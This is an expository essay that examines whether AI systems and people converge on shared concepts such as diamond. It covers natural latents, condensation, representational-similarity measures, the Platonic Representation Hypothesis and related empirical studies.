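For a lump of diamond, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact arrangements of atoms in two well-separated chunks of the stone. Both chunks are nearly pure carbon and have the same crystal lattice, with the same spacing and orientation. They also have the same temperature, because diamond conducts heat several times better than copper. Either chunk alone is enough to work out these shared properties. What remains is mostly the jiggling of individual atoms, which is nearly independent between the chunks. So the natural latent is roughly the stone's composition, lattice,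 orientation and temperature.

Hardness can be measured from either chunk, so it satisfies redundancy. But hardness alone would not be a natural latent, because it leaves out other things the chunks share, such as temperature. By the theorem, the full natural latent must determine anything that can be worked out from either chunk, including hardness, which follows from the composition and the lattice.

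This latent describes one stone on one day, so it is much more specific than the concept of diamond. For a latent closer to the concept, let X₁ be a thousand diamonds from a mine in Botswana and X₂ a thousand from a mine in Canada. Either batch is enough to learn that diamond has a density of about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, bends light strongly and scratches almost everything. An AI that had studied only the Canadian stones and a person who had studied only the Botswanan ones could both learn these same facts.

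Real diamonds meet the conditions only roughly. Sound waves cross the whole stone, so the vibrations of the two chunks aren't fully independent, and both chunks may share a crack that the lattice doesn't account for. Nitrogen is often spread unevenly, which can make one end yellower than the other, so a chunk from the clear end is a poor guide to the rest. Some diamonds are masses of small crystals that point in all directions, so a single chunk doesn't show which way the lattice points elsewhere. The conditions hold best for the basic lattice and the nearly pure carbon composition, which are the features that make the stone diamond.

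The natural latent can also be finer than the human concept. A small chip from a jade carving is enough to tell whether the carving is nephrite or jadeite, so a natural latent for the carving would distinguish the two minerals, although the everyday concept of jade does not. This is a mild failure of human-compatibility, because the latent determines whether something is jade, but knowing that something is jade doesn't determine the latent. The theorem also doesn't settle how to treat carbon-13. Two chunks of diamond contain the same small percentage of it, so that percentage is part of what they have in common, but whoever sets a goal still has to decide whether those atoms should count towards it.

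### Information that is present but unusable

The theorem doesn't prove that a neural network will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest two plausible reasons why it might. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two parts have in common, so storing it would help a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be worked out from any one part, so relying on it would help a system that must work when some of its inputs are missing.

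Even a perfect match in information could be useless in practice. Suppose Bob encrypts his list of 500 rolls and loses the key. With unlimited computing power, he could still recover the list and count the sixes, so H(Λ_A | Λ_B) remains essentially zero. But nobody could do this in a reasonable time. People who hope to find an AI's concept of diamond expect it to be fairly easy to read, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023 and said his main area of work was how systems encode their abstractions.

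A related dispute is whether the theory implicitly depends on a particular way of measuring similarity. Things can form a tight cluster by one measure and not by another. Colours, for example, may cluster when described by hue and lightness but not by amounts of red, green and blue. If natural concepts are clusters, something has to make one measure the right one. Defenders reply that the theory uses information, which doesn't depend on distances. In their example, a computer draws dots from two overlapping groups and then warps the picture until no clusters are visible. Someone with the data can still work out the rule that generated the dots, and use it to make a good guess about which group each dot came from.

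This reply works for changes within each part of the world, since relabelling every state of X₁ doesn't change the information it shares with X₂. It doesn't work for changes that mix the parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, either both at +1 or both at −1. Someone who describes them by their two positions finds one bit of shared information, since either position reveals the other. Someone who describes them by their midpoint and the gap between them finds none, because the gap is always zero. Both descriptions are complete, and physicists often use ones like the second. So information theory still needs a privileged way of dividing up the world, even though it doesn't need a privileged measure of similarity.

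The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth argues that this division comes from physics, because influences spread from each place to its neighbours and an animal's senses don't normally deliver mixtures of five distant places at once. This seems good enough for a diamond, since people and robots will both find it natural to treat the two ends of a stone as separate parts. It is less clear what the parts of something like a contract would be.

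A commenter on an earlier essay, *Natural latents: the concepts*, worried more generally that the theory was circular, because it begins with things people already recognise, such as dogs, and works backwards to a definition that fits them. Thermodynamics seemed more objective to the commenter because it began with a puzzle about how heat moves things and only later arrived at its abstractions. The same complaint could be made against anyone who picks out lattice and composition as a diamond's natural latent, since they already know what chemists look for.

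The remedy would be to compute the abstractions directly from a simulation, as Wentworth planned to do in 2021. He hoped to build a measuring tool that people could point at any environment to get a list of its natural concepts. Two years later, critics complained that no major test had appeared. Wentworth replied that he was running small experiments and still working out what to measure. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the field at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

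### Concepts that cover only some of the parts

Natural latents are hard to apply to a mass of small diamond crystals because only chunks from the same crystal share a direction. Condensation, a rival theory by Sam Eisenstat, handles such cases by dividing knowledge into pieces and attaching each piece to the observations it is about. Answering a question about some of the observations requires reading every piece attached to any of them. A good arrangement keeps this reading as short as possible for every question.

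*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin flip decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic carries one bit of information, and each of the three word choices adds one more.

- If the three words are stored separately, each takes two bits. A question about the first two words then costs four bits of reading, although they contain only three bits of information, because the topic is in there twice.
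- If the topic is stored once and attached to all three words, the same question costs three bits, which is the minimum.
- If the topic is attached only to the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy, and the cost goes back up to four.

Eisenstat proved that if two arrangements both achieve the minimum for every question, then for any group of observations, the pieces attached to the whole group contain the same information in both arrangements. This includes pieces that are also attached to observations outside the group. An approximate version of the theorem covers arrangements that come close to the minimum. In the mass of crystals, "carbon in a diamond lattice" would be attached to every chunk, and each crystal's direction only to that crystal's chunks. Another efficient arrangement would have to do much the same.

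Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theorem, in which one piece is attached to every observation and each of the others to a single observation. They also explain when a perfect arrangement exists. Each piece must be recoverable from any single observation it is attached to, which is the redundancy condition again, and the pieces must satisfy certain independence conditions. Condensation therefore extends natural latents to concepts at several levels, but it still requires a world in which small samples reveal a lot. It also counts only how much has to be read, not how much computation is needed, so Bob's encrypted list would be as much of a problem here.

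Ordinary scenes may not meet these conditions very well. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, uses the example of a tree and one of its branches. If the tree is far bigger than the branch, someone can work out the tree's overall shape without looking at the branch, and the two concepts separate cleanly. If they are closer in size, each concept carries some information about the other, and the theorem no longer pairs concepts one to one. At best, each concept in one arrangement corresponds to a few in the other. Eisenstat's main worked example uses sums of dice rolls as observations, and he asks for less artificial examples.

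Kirchner tried the scoring on features extracted from small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, one standard method of extracting features got 86% of the way to the best possible score. This is encouraging for the scoring method, but Kirchner notes that he didn't test whether two arrangements that score well agree with each other, which is the part that matters for shared concepts.

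### Does the observer decide which concepts are useful?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems are alike, not because of anything about the world. If one robot has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. A person who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one. A tarantula won't understand what Bulgaria is, however much information about the country it is exposed to.

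The essay's best example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of any pixel it reaches. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If it has plenty of memory, it can store what to do for each pixel without forming any concepts. If long programs are penalised, it will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second player has the same memory limits and sees the same grid, but scores points for a white rim around a black central square, so it will form the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead. The hypothesis can therefore hold only if the two systems have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. With so many conditions, it starts to look like the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

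Human navigators with nearly identical brains, for example, have developed different concepts of the same sea because they used different tools to cross it. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* described how traditional Polynesian sailors keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The sailors, in turn, had trouble understanding maps drawn from above.

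Wentworth replied to *Abstractions are not Natural* that the hypothesis requires only some of these conditions. Two systems need mostly the same surroundings, but they don't need the same senses if they are capable enough. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, for example, but they found both concepts useful once they had the instruments. The systems don't need similar goals or limits either. Wentworth said that if differences like these kept capable systems from converging, that would be clear evidence against the hypothesis. He reasoned that a system must use natural abstractions to get correct answers with a practical amount of computation. Simulating everything atom by atom is correct but takes far too much computation, while using bad abstractions takes little computation but gives wrong answers.

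Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same grid. To predict the second player's next move, the first would have to learn "rim" and "middle", even though those concepts wouldn't improve its own score. This is a good reply, and it also applies to diamond. A mining robot that works alone might never need to tell diamond from other hard stones, but one that sells to jewellers will have to learn which stones they will accept.

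The appeal to capability makes the claim harder to refute, though, because whenever two systems fail to share a concept, a defender can say that one of them wasn't capable enough yet. Wentworth also predicts that weaker systems should each use some subset of the same discrete list of concepts, with nothing in between. Researchers could test this by looking for learners whose concepts vary continuously, such as a series of robots whose concept changes gradually from "hard stone" to "diamond" as their training changes.

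### Sharks, dolphins and networks

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a weaker alternative from 2026, accommodates many of these objections and is modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but developed similar bodies because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. That shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look very different from sharks even though they hunt in the same water. Likewise, learners should form similar concepts when their data, pressures and architecture (the basic design of the network) are similar, but may not when these differ.

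Nearly every learner is under pressure to compress what it observes. Describing an apple atom by atom takes roughly 10²⁵ numbers, while treating it as an object takes only a few, such as its position and speed. The other pressures come from shared surroundings, and some are shared more widely than others. Everything in our universe is subject to the same physics. People and most robots also deal mainly with things measured in metres, seconds and kilograms. Many have similar senses, especially vision, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

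The hypothesis therefore predicts that visiting aliens, for example, would be more likely to share some of our concepts than others. They would probably have arithmetic, geometry and some idea of objects that last over time. If they lived at our scale, they might well have solids, liquids, containers and tools. They would be likely to have chairs, money and promises only if they studied human culture. Diamond falls in the middle. Aliens who did chemistry would very likely have a concept of carbon arranged in diamond's lattice, but the category of gemstones depends on what people find beautiful.

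A learner's architecture also affects which concepts it forms. Image classifiers seem to form more human-like categories when they are designed to compare several resolutions of the same picture, even though the pictures come from the same sources. If the world alone determined the categories, this change should make little difference to a capable learner.

The two hypotheses often predict the same thing, so most evidence for one also supports the other. Their predictions differ when the learner changes. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, agreement about diamond should survive a change of senses, goals or architecture and improve as systems become more capable. If the convergent abstraction hypothesis is right, any of these changes could break that agreement. Two systems might also agree about every ordinary stone but disagree about cases found by searching hard for differences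 between their concepts.

The convergent hypothesis is the weaker claim and currently fits the evidence better, since the AI systems compared so far mostly have similar architectures and learn from similar human data. But diamond is a good candidate for the stronger hypothesis. Its lattice affects how the stone scratches, weighs, conducts heat and bends light, so learners with very different senses would each have some way to detect it. A fairer test than comparing two image networks would be to train one system on photographs of stones and another only on scratching and weighing them, then check whether both classify the same stones as diamond.

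## Do separately trained AI systems form the same representations?

Representational similarity is the extent to which two neural networks represent the same items as similar to one another. For example, two networks match on diamond, moissanite and banana if both represent diamond as close to moissanite and far from banana. Researchers compare these relationships because they can't compare the networks' activations number by number. One network may represent a photograph of a diamond with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and even two networks of the same size may store the same property in different places.

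### Two scores that can disagree

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global score, because every pair of items counts towards it. For each system, subtract the average activations, then multiply the remaining numbers for item i by those for item j, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives Kᵢⱼ for one system and Lᵢⱼ for the other. CKA measures how closely the two sets of results match:

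CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means both systems have the same pattern of similarities, apart from overall scale, and a score of 0 means the patterns have nothing in common.

To compute the mutual nearest neighbours score, researchers list the k most similar items to each item in each system and calculate the fraction of items the two lists share. The score is the average of these fractions over all items. It is a local score because it ignores everything outside the lists.

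Suppose three systems describe each item with a single number. The CKA between any two systems is then the square of the ordinary correlation between their numbers. The items include carborundum, a dark industrial form of silicon carbide, which is the same compound as moissanite.

| Item | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moissanite | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Graphite | 3 | 100 | 1 |
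| Carborundum | 4 | 101 | 3 |
| Banana | 100 | 103 | 100 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in systems A and B, so their local score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. Their CKA is only 0.21 because A's big gap is between the banana and everything else, while B's is between the two clear stones and the rest.

Systems A and C have a CKA of 0.998 because both place banana far from the other items, and that distance dominates the score. Yet every item has a different nearest neighbour in the two systems. Diamond is closest to moissanite in A, which looks like it, and to graphite in C, which is also carbon. Someone who saw only the CKA score would wrongly conclude that the two systems represent diamond in the same way.

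### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the networks are supposedly learning to represent the reality that produces them.

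The first comparison covered 78 image networks and used each photograph's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. Each network was also tested on 19 other classification tasks, and a task counted as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best score. Networks that solved many tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones differed both from one another and from the strong ones. However, 49 of the networks shared one small design and mostly learned from unusual image collections, some of them artificial, so the weak networks may have differed because of their training data.

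The more surprising test compared image networks, which received pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image networks. The best pair scored 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. That is far above the 0.1 or so that two unrelated networks would share with 1,024 pictures, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement. Longer and more detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that some of the gap comes from what captions leave out.

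"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained AI systems might converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that convergence occurs in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best such network gives each pair a similarity equal to the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than by chance, plus a constant. If diamonds and rings occur together eight times as often as by chance, their similarity is 3 plus that constant, using logarithms to base 2. Now suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same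 ones. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so an image network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Real captions don't meet this condition, since "diamond ring" fits pictures of thousands of different rings.

### Larger networks look more alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that much of the apparent convergence on global scores came from two measurement biases that make larger networks look more similar.

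The first comes from width, the number of activations in a layer. When a layer has thousands of activations and the test has only about a thousand items, some patterns will match by accident. The expected CKA between two unrelated networks therefore grows with the ratio of activations to items. In the comparison of images and captions, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. Width barely affects neighbour overlap, because the chance level of overlap depends on k and the number of items.

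The other bias comes from depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a good match is more likely to arise by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to see how high a score could get by chance. They then chose a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, set any raw score below it to zero, and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement was still 1. If the threshold were 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.44 would become (0.44 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.20.

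They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Networks that process video gave similar results. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They named this view after Aristotle, Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. That seems right, since Huh and colleagues had used neighbour overlap for their main results.

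*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distances. For each network, it finds the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, then counts how many links two networks share, regardless of their lengths. This score also held up after the correction and rose with network size. Across the same 204 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

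The near-perfect correlation partly follows from how the score is defined. This shortest set of links always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of the set, so the score is less global than it sounds.

Their results on distance are more informative. You and colleagues reduced each shared link's weight according to how much its length differed between the two networks. On a moderate setting, where a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to 39%, both scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original level. On a setting ten times stricter, they fell below 6%, and larger networks had little advantage left. The moderate result is roughly what a typical mismatch of 10% would produce. Distances between items in a large network tend to be similar to begin with, so a 10% mismatch is weaker agreement than it may sound.

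Even a mismatch of that size could matter for diamond. Suppose that in one system a yellow diamond lies at a distance of 0.90 from a typical diamond, and moissanite at 1.00. A cut-off of 0.95 separates them. In a second system the distances are 0.85 and 0.93, so the order is the same, but the same cut-off would wrongly include moissanite. Two systems with shared neighbours could therefore have the same ranking of what is most like a diamond but need different cut-offs. People could transfer the ranking from one system to the other, but they would need new examples to find the boundary.

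### Models that learn about matter from atoms

Diamond appears mostly as jewellery in the training data of image networks and language models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test for physical concepts. It compared 59 models, most of them built for chemistry, materials science or biology. Many take the three-dimensional positions of the atoms in a molecule or crystal and predict its energy and the forces on its atoms. Others take molecules written as strings of letters, or work with proteins. Three are general language models. The 59 aren't all independent, since they include eleven versions of one design and eight of another.

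The researchers gave the models samples of 50,000 structures each from collections of molecules, crystals and proteins, and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. Their main score works like CKA but counts only pairs in which one item is among the other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models.

Models given the positions of the atoms in small molecules formed very similar representations to one another. So did models given strings that list which atoms are bonded but not their positions. Similarity between the two groups was lower, but still higher than the best score between image and language networks on the same measure. Both groups had access to much of the same information, because these molecules were close to their resting shapes, which the bonds largely determine.

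The general language models did about as well as the specialised string readers when given the same strings. They did much worse with lists of raw atomic coordinates, which led to representations close to noise. When the researchers let one of these models write out its reasoning, it counted nine carbon atoms in a list that contained seven.

Models that process a protein's sequence and models that process its folded structure had representations that matched almost twice as well as those of the best comparable pairs of small-molecule models.

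#### Where the better models agree

For inorganic crystals, the models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to those of the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Within families of models, representations also moved closer to UMA Medium's as the models grew and improved. For small molecules, the models converged towards a different top performer, a version of Orb V3.

One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules quite differently from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. That is plausible, since Orb V3 beats it on a more varied benchmark. But MACE-OFF still shows that a model can be accurate on familiar molecules without sharing the usual representation.

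For familiar crystals, the similarity of two models' representations depended more on their training data than on their design. Two models of different designs, eSEN and EqV2, had more similar representations when trained on the same crystals than two eSEN models trained on different ones. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, under which similarity depends on shared data, better than the claim that capable learners will find the same concepts whatever data they are trained on. The models that predict energies were also trained on answers from the same family of approximate quantum calculations, so some of their similarity could come from those calculations, including any errors in them.

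Model size seems unlikely to explain the main results. With 50,000 items, a layer of 1,000 activations has a ratio of width to items of only 0.02, and the researchers didn't search for the best pair of layers. The trend for small molecules deserves more caution because it is based on a global score and only 1,000 structures.

#### Agreement from knowing too little

Most of the crystal models had never trained on anything like the large molecules in the OMol25 dataset. On these molecules, nearly all of them predicted energies poorly, but their representations became more alike by global measures.

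The researchers examined this with a measure called information imbalance, which takes each item's nearest neighbour in one model and checks how near the two are in another. If they are usually very near, the first model contains the information that the second one uses. On familiar crystals, the weak models contained largely unrelated information, as if each had found its own poor solution. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models contained almost the same information, but it left out features needed to tell large molecules apart. Their representations were now grouped by model design rather than by training data.

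A high similarity score between two systems is evidence of a shared concept only if both can make the distinctions the concept requires. Two people who can't tell any stones apart, for example, will agree completely about which stones are alike. For diamond, researchers would need to check that both systems can tell it from moissanite before treating their agreement as meaningful.

#### Was diamond in the tests?

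Carbon appeared throughout the tests, but mostly in organic molecules. Molecules in the small-molecule collection have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. Neopentane, with five carbon atoms, would fit, but adamantane, the single diamond cage, has ten and would be too large.

A carbon crystal such as diamond would belong in one of the two collections of inorganic materials. The larger has more than 118 million structures, so it probably includes diamond, but Edamadaka and colleagues don't name diamond or graphite or report results for either.

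It isn't obvious what a separate result for diamond would show. Diamond and graphite differ in energy by only about 0.02 electronvolts per atom, so a model that only had to predict energy would gain little by separating them. A model that also had to predict forces would gain more, because graphite's layers slide easily and diamond's lattice is very rigid. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving the models diamond, lonsdaleite, graphite, silicon and silicon carbide, and checking whether each model puts lonsdaleite closest to diamond. The study is good evidence that models of matter share a lot of structure in how they represent familiar materials, but only indirect evidence about diamond.

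### Translating one system into another

If two systems arrange their items in nearly the same shape, we should be able to rotate and stretch one arrangement to fit the other without knowing in advance which items correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text encoders, which are networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its method, vec2vec, learns to convert each encoder's embeddings into a common form and back. The training data never includes the same passage encoded by both encoders.

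In one test, the translated embedding was closer to the correct passage than to any other candidate 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct passage ranked about 4,169th on average. This agreement is stronger than that found between image networks and language models, though both encoders here were trained on text.

Average closeness can be misleading. In the same tests, a comparison method's translations for one pair of encoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. vec2vec scored only slightly higher, at 0.87, but it ranked the correct passage first 95% of the time, while the other method almost never did. Similarly, a translation of "diamond" could be close to the correct embedding but even closer to the one for "sapphire".

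### Do the same individual features reappear?

Someone who wants to find diamond inside an AI needs to find a particular feature, ideally one that other systems also have, and not just a similar overall arrangement. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same visual pattern in several separately trained image networks. In language models, researchers usually search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a long dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations by adding only a few of them.

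The features in a dictionary depend partly on the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. One dictionary could therefore have a "diamond" feature that another lacks, even though the language model is the same.

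Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result for a smaller and older model, GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

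Removing the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. The stable features more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. If diamond has a feature of its own, that feature seems more likely to be stable, though the researchers didn't test particular concepts.

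The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activations every time, so they weren't just noise. For example, one dictionary might have features for "gemstone" and "very hard", and another for "diamond jewellery" and "industrial diamond". Both could capture the same information, but neither would have a single feature for "diamond".

A crosscoder compares features across two language models by learning one dictionary for both, so that each entry has a direction in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) warns that this method favours shared features, because an entry that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the error twice. A long list of shared features may therefore overstate how much two models have in common. The method can also work poorly on models of different designs. *Sparse Crosscoders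 for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard language model with one that sends each input through only some of its parts. It found far fewer features specific to the second model than to the first, but nobody had yet checked what the features meant. It also concluded that the method needs significant changes before it can capture such differences well.

### Do AI scientists settle on the same theory?

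Physicists have more than one correct theory of a swinging pendulum. For ordinary systems like this one, the Hamiltonian approach starts from the energy of motion plus the stored energy, and the Lagrangian approach starts from the energy of motion minus the stored energy. Their equations differ but predict the same swing. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tested which approach neural networks would learn when they could learn either.

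Their network learns a single quantity for each physical system, then predicts acceleration by combining 172 mathematical terms, most of them built from that quantity. It combines the terms the same way for every system. The researchers trained up to 1,000 copies from different random seeds. Each copy started with a mass on a spring and then received harder problems, including a pendulum, gravity and a spring moving near the speed of light. The researchers classified each network's theory by whether its learned quantity was closer to the sum of kinetic and potential energy or to the difference between them.

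On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned something like the Hamiltonian. As the problems became harder, most shifted towards the Lagrangian and used fewer terms. Some networks that had predicted the easy systems well failed on the next one, so their theories fit only the systems they had already seen. This supports the idea that more varied tasks leave fewer workable representations.

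There are good reasons to interpret the agreement cautiously. Among 50 networks trained on the same system, the weights on individual terms varied widely, but the main pattern in their final activations was strongly correlated. Some correlation was inevitable because these activations add up to the predicted acceleration, which every successful network gets right. The design also required each network to derive its predictions from one energy-like quantity, which rules out many other theories. Finally, the data came in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian, while the Hamiltonian would often need a conversion first. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the shift. Networks given the data in other coordinates might have settled on a different theory.

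### Shared relations or a shared reality?

Several philosophical replies to the Platonic hypothesis accept its measurements but reject its conclusion. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics compares only relations among data. In the idealised proof, the networks converge on how often things occur together, and the proof doesn't require an ideal reality behind those frequencies. On this view, these frequencies reflect what people do under physical constraints, including what they photograph and write about, and would change if people's habits did. For example, diamonds and engagement rings now constantly appear together in pictures and text, but diamond engagement rings became standard only in the twentieth century. Although the stones themselves haven't changed, a network trained on older material might relate diamonds to other concepts differently.

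*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that embeddings share a structure, but objects that the events behind the data aren't representations, so representations can't converge to them. Huh and colleagues could reply that they mean convergence to a statistical model of those events, which is a representation. That would answer the objection but make their hypothesis more modest than its name suggests.

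*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the objection that matters most for diamond. It draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what makes a mental state represent "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in bad light" if both can trigger it. Suppose two image networks each have a state that becomes active for both diamonds and well-cut moissanite. Even perfect similarity between the networks wouldn't settle whether that state represents "diamond" and is sometimes activated wrongly, or represents "diamond or moissanite" and is always activated correctly.

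Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. If the network uses it to infer that the stone is pure carbon, then it makes sense to count the state's activation for moissanite as an error. If the network only uses it to predict that the stone will sparkle, there may be no error. They recommend comparing what activations do in particular tasks as well as how similar their patterns are.

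Comparing a network trained on photographs of stones with one trained on their weights and measurements would also help, because moissanite is about 9% less dense than diamond. If each network had a state that picked out the same stones, those states probably wouldn't represent "diamond or moissanite".

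## Do AI systems sort physical things the way people do?

AI systems that agree with one another could still disagree with people. To compare AI systems with people, researchers often use a task from psychology in which a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. People who see a tomato, milk and a table may pair the tomato with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, they may pair the milk with the wine instead.

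Researchers usually take the human answers from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. It includes 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Those judgments cover only about 0.4% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible trios of objects, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate the rest.

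### Turning odd ones out into dimensions

The model gives each object a list of numbers, w, with one number for each dimension and none below zero. It measures how similar two objects are by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives wᵢ·wⱼ. The probability that people pair i with j and reject k is then:

P(i and j) = exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·wₖ) + exp(wⱼ·wₖ)]

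Suppose there are only two dimensions, "clear" and "mined". Diamond has the list (1.5, 1), glass (1.5, 0) and coal (0, 1.5). The similarities are 2.25 for diamond and glass, 1.5 for diamond and coal, and 0 for glass and coal. The model predicts that 63% of people will reject coal, 30% glass and 7% diamond. If a banana with the list (0, 0) replaces the glass, the model predicts that 69% will pair diamond with coal, up from 30%, although the lists for diamond and coal haven't changed.

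Training finds the dimensions without anyone choosing them in advance. The lists start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to make the choices people made more probable. A small penalty on every number above zero pushes the useless dimensions to zero. For the THINGS objects, 66 dimensions remain, and most are easy to name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions "metallic", "artificial" and "valuable or precious", the last of which presumably applies to diamonds.

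Even a perfect model couldn't predict every answer, because people disagree. If 60% of people reject coal, a model that always rejects it will be right 60% of the time. Guessing gets 33% on THINGS, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable score at about 67%. E and colleagues use 69%.

### Agreement on everyday objects

E and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, a family of multimodal models (language models that also take pictures), on 453,642 trios.

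| System | Same choice as people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, answering at once | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, answering at once | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, reasoning first | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, reasoning first | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, after training on human choices | 57% |
| Highest achievable | 69% |

The largest model scored 11% of the way from guessing to the highest achievable score when it answered at once, and 62% of the way when it reasoned first. Its weights were the same both times, so the score depends on how a model uses its concepts as well as on which concepts it has. When E and colleagues told the 4B model which human dimension had mattered most for a trio and made it reason about that dimension, its agreement with people fell from 53% to 49%.

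In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to AI systems. From 4.7 million choices made by language models and multimodal models, they again recovered 66 dimensions that people could interpret. Objects clustered much as they do in human minds, though Du and colleagues say that the models' representations and people's aren't identical. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that the multimodal models matched people's choices better than the language models did.

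Networks that only classify or compare images match people's sorting less well. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 of these networks. They reduced each network's similarities among 22,248 photographs to 50 dimensions and measured how reliably each dimension reappeared in the other networks. They also asked people what the photographs that scored highest on a dimension had in common. People could make no sense of 78% of the dimensions that rarely reappeared, but only 4% of the most widely shared ones. Most of the other widely shared dimensions were about kinds of object, such as animals or food.

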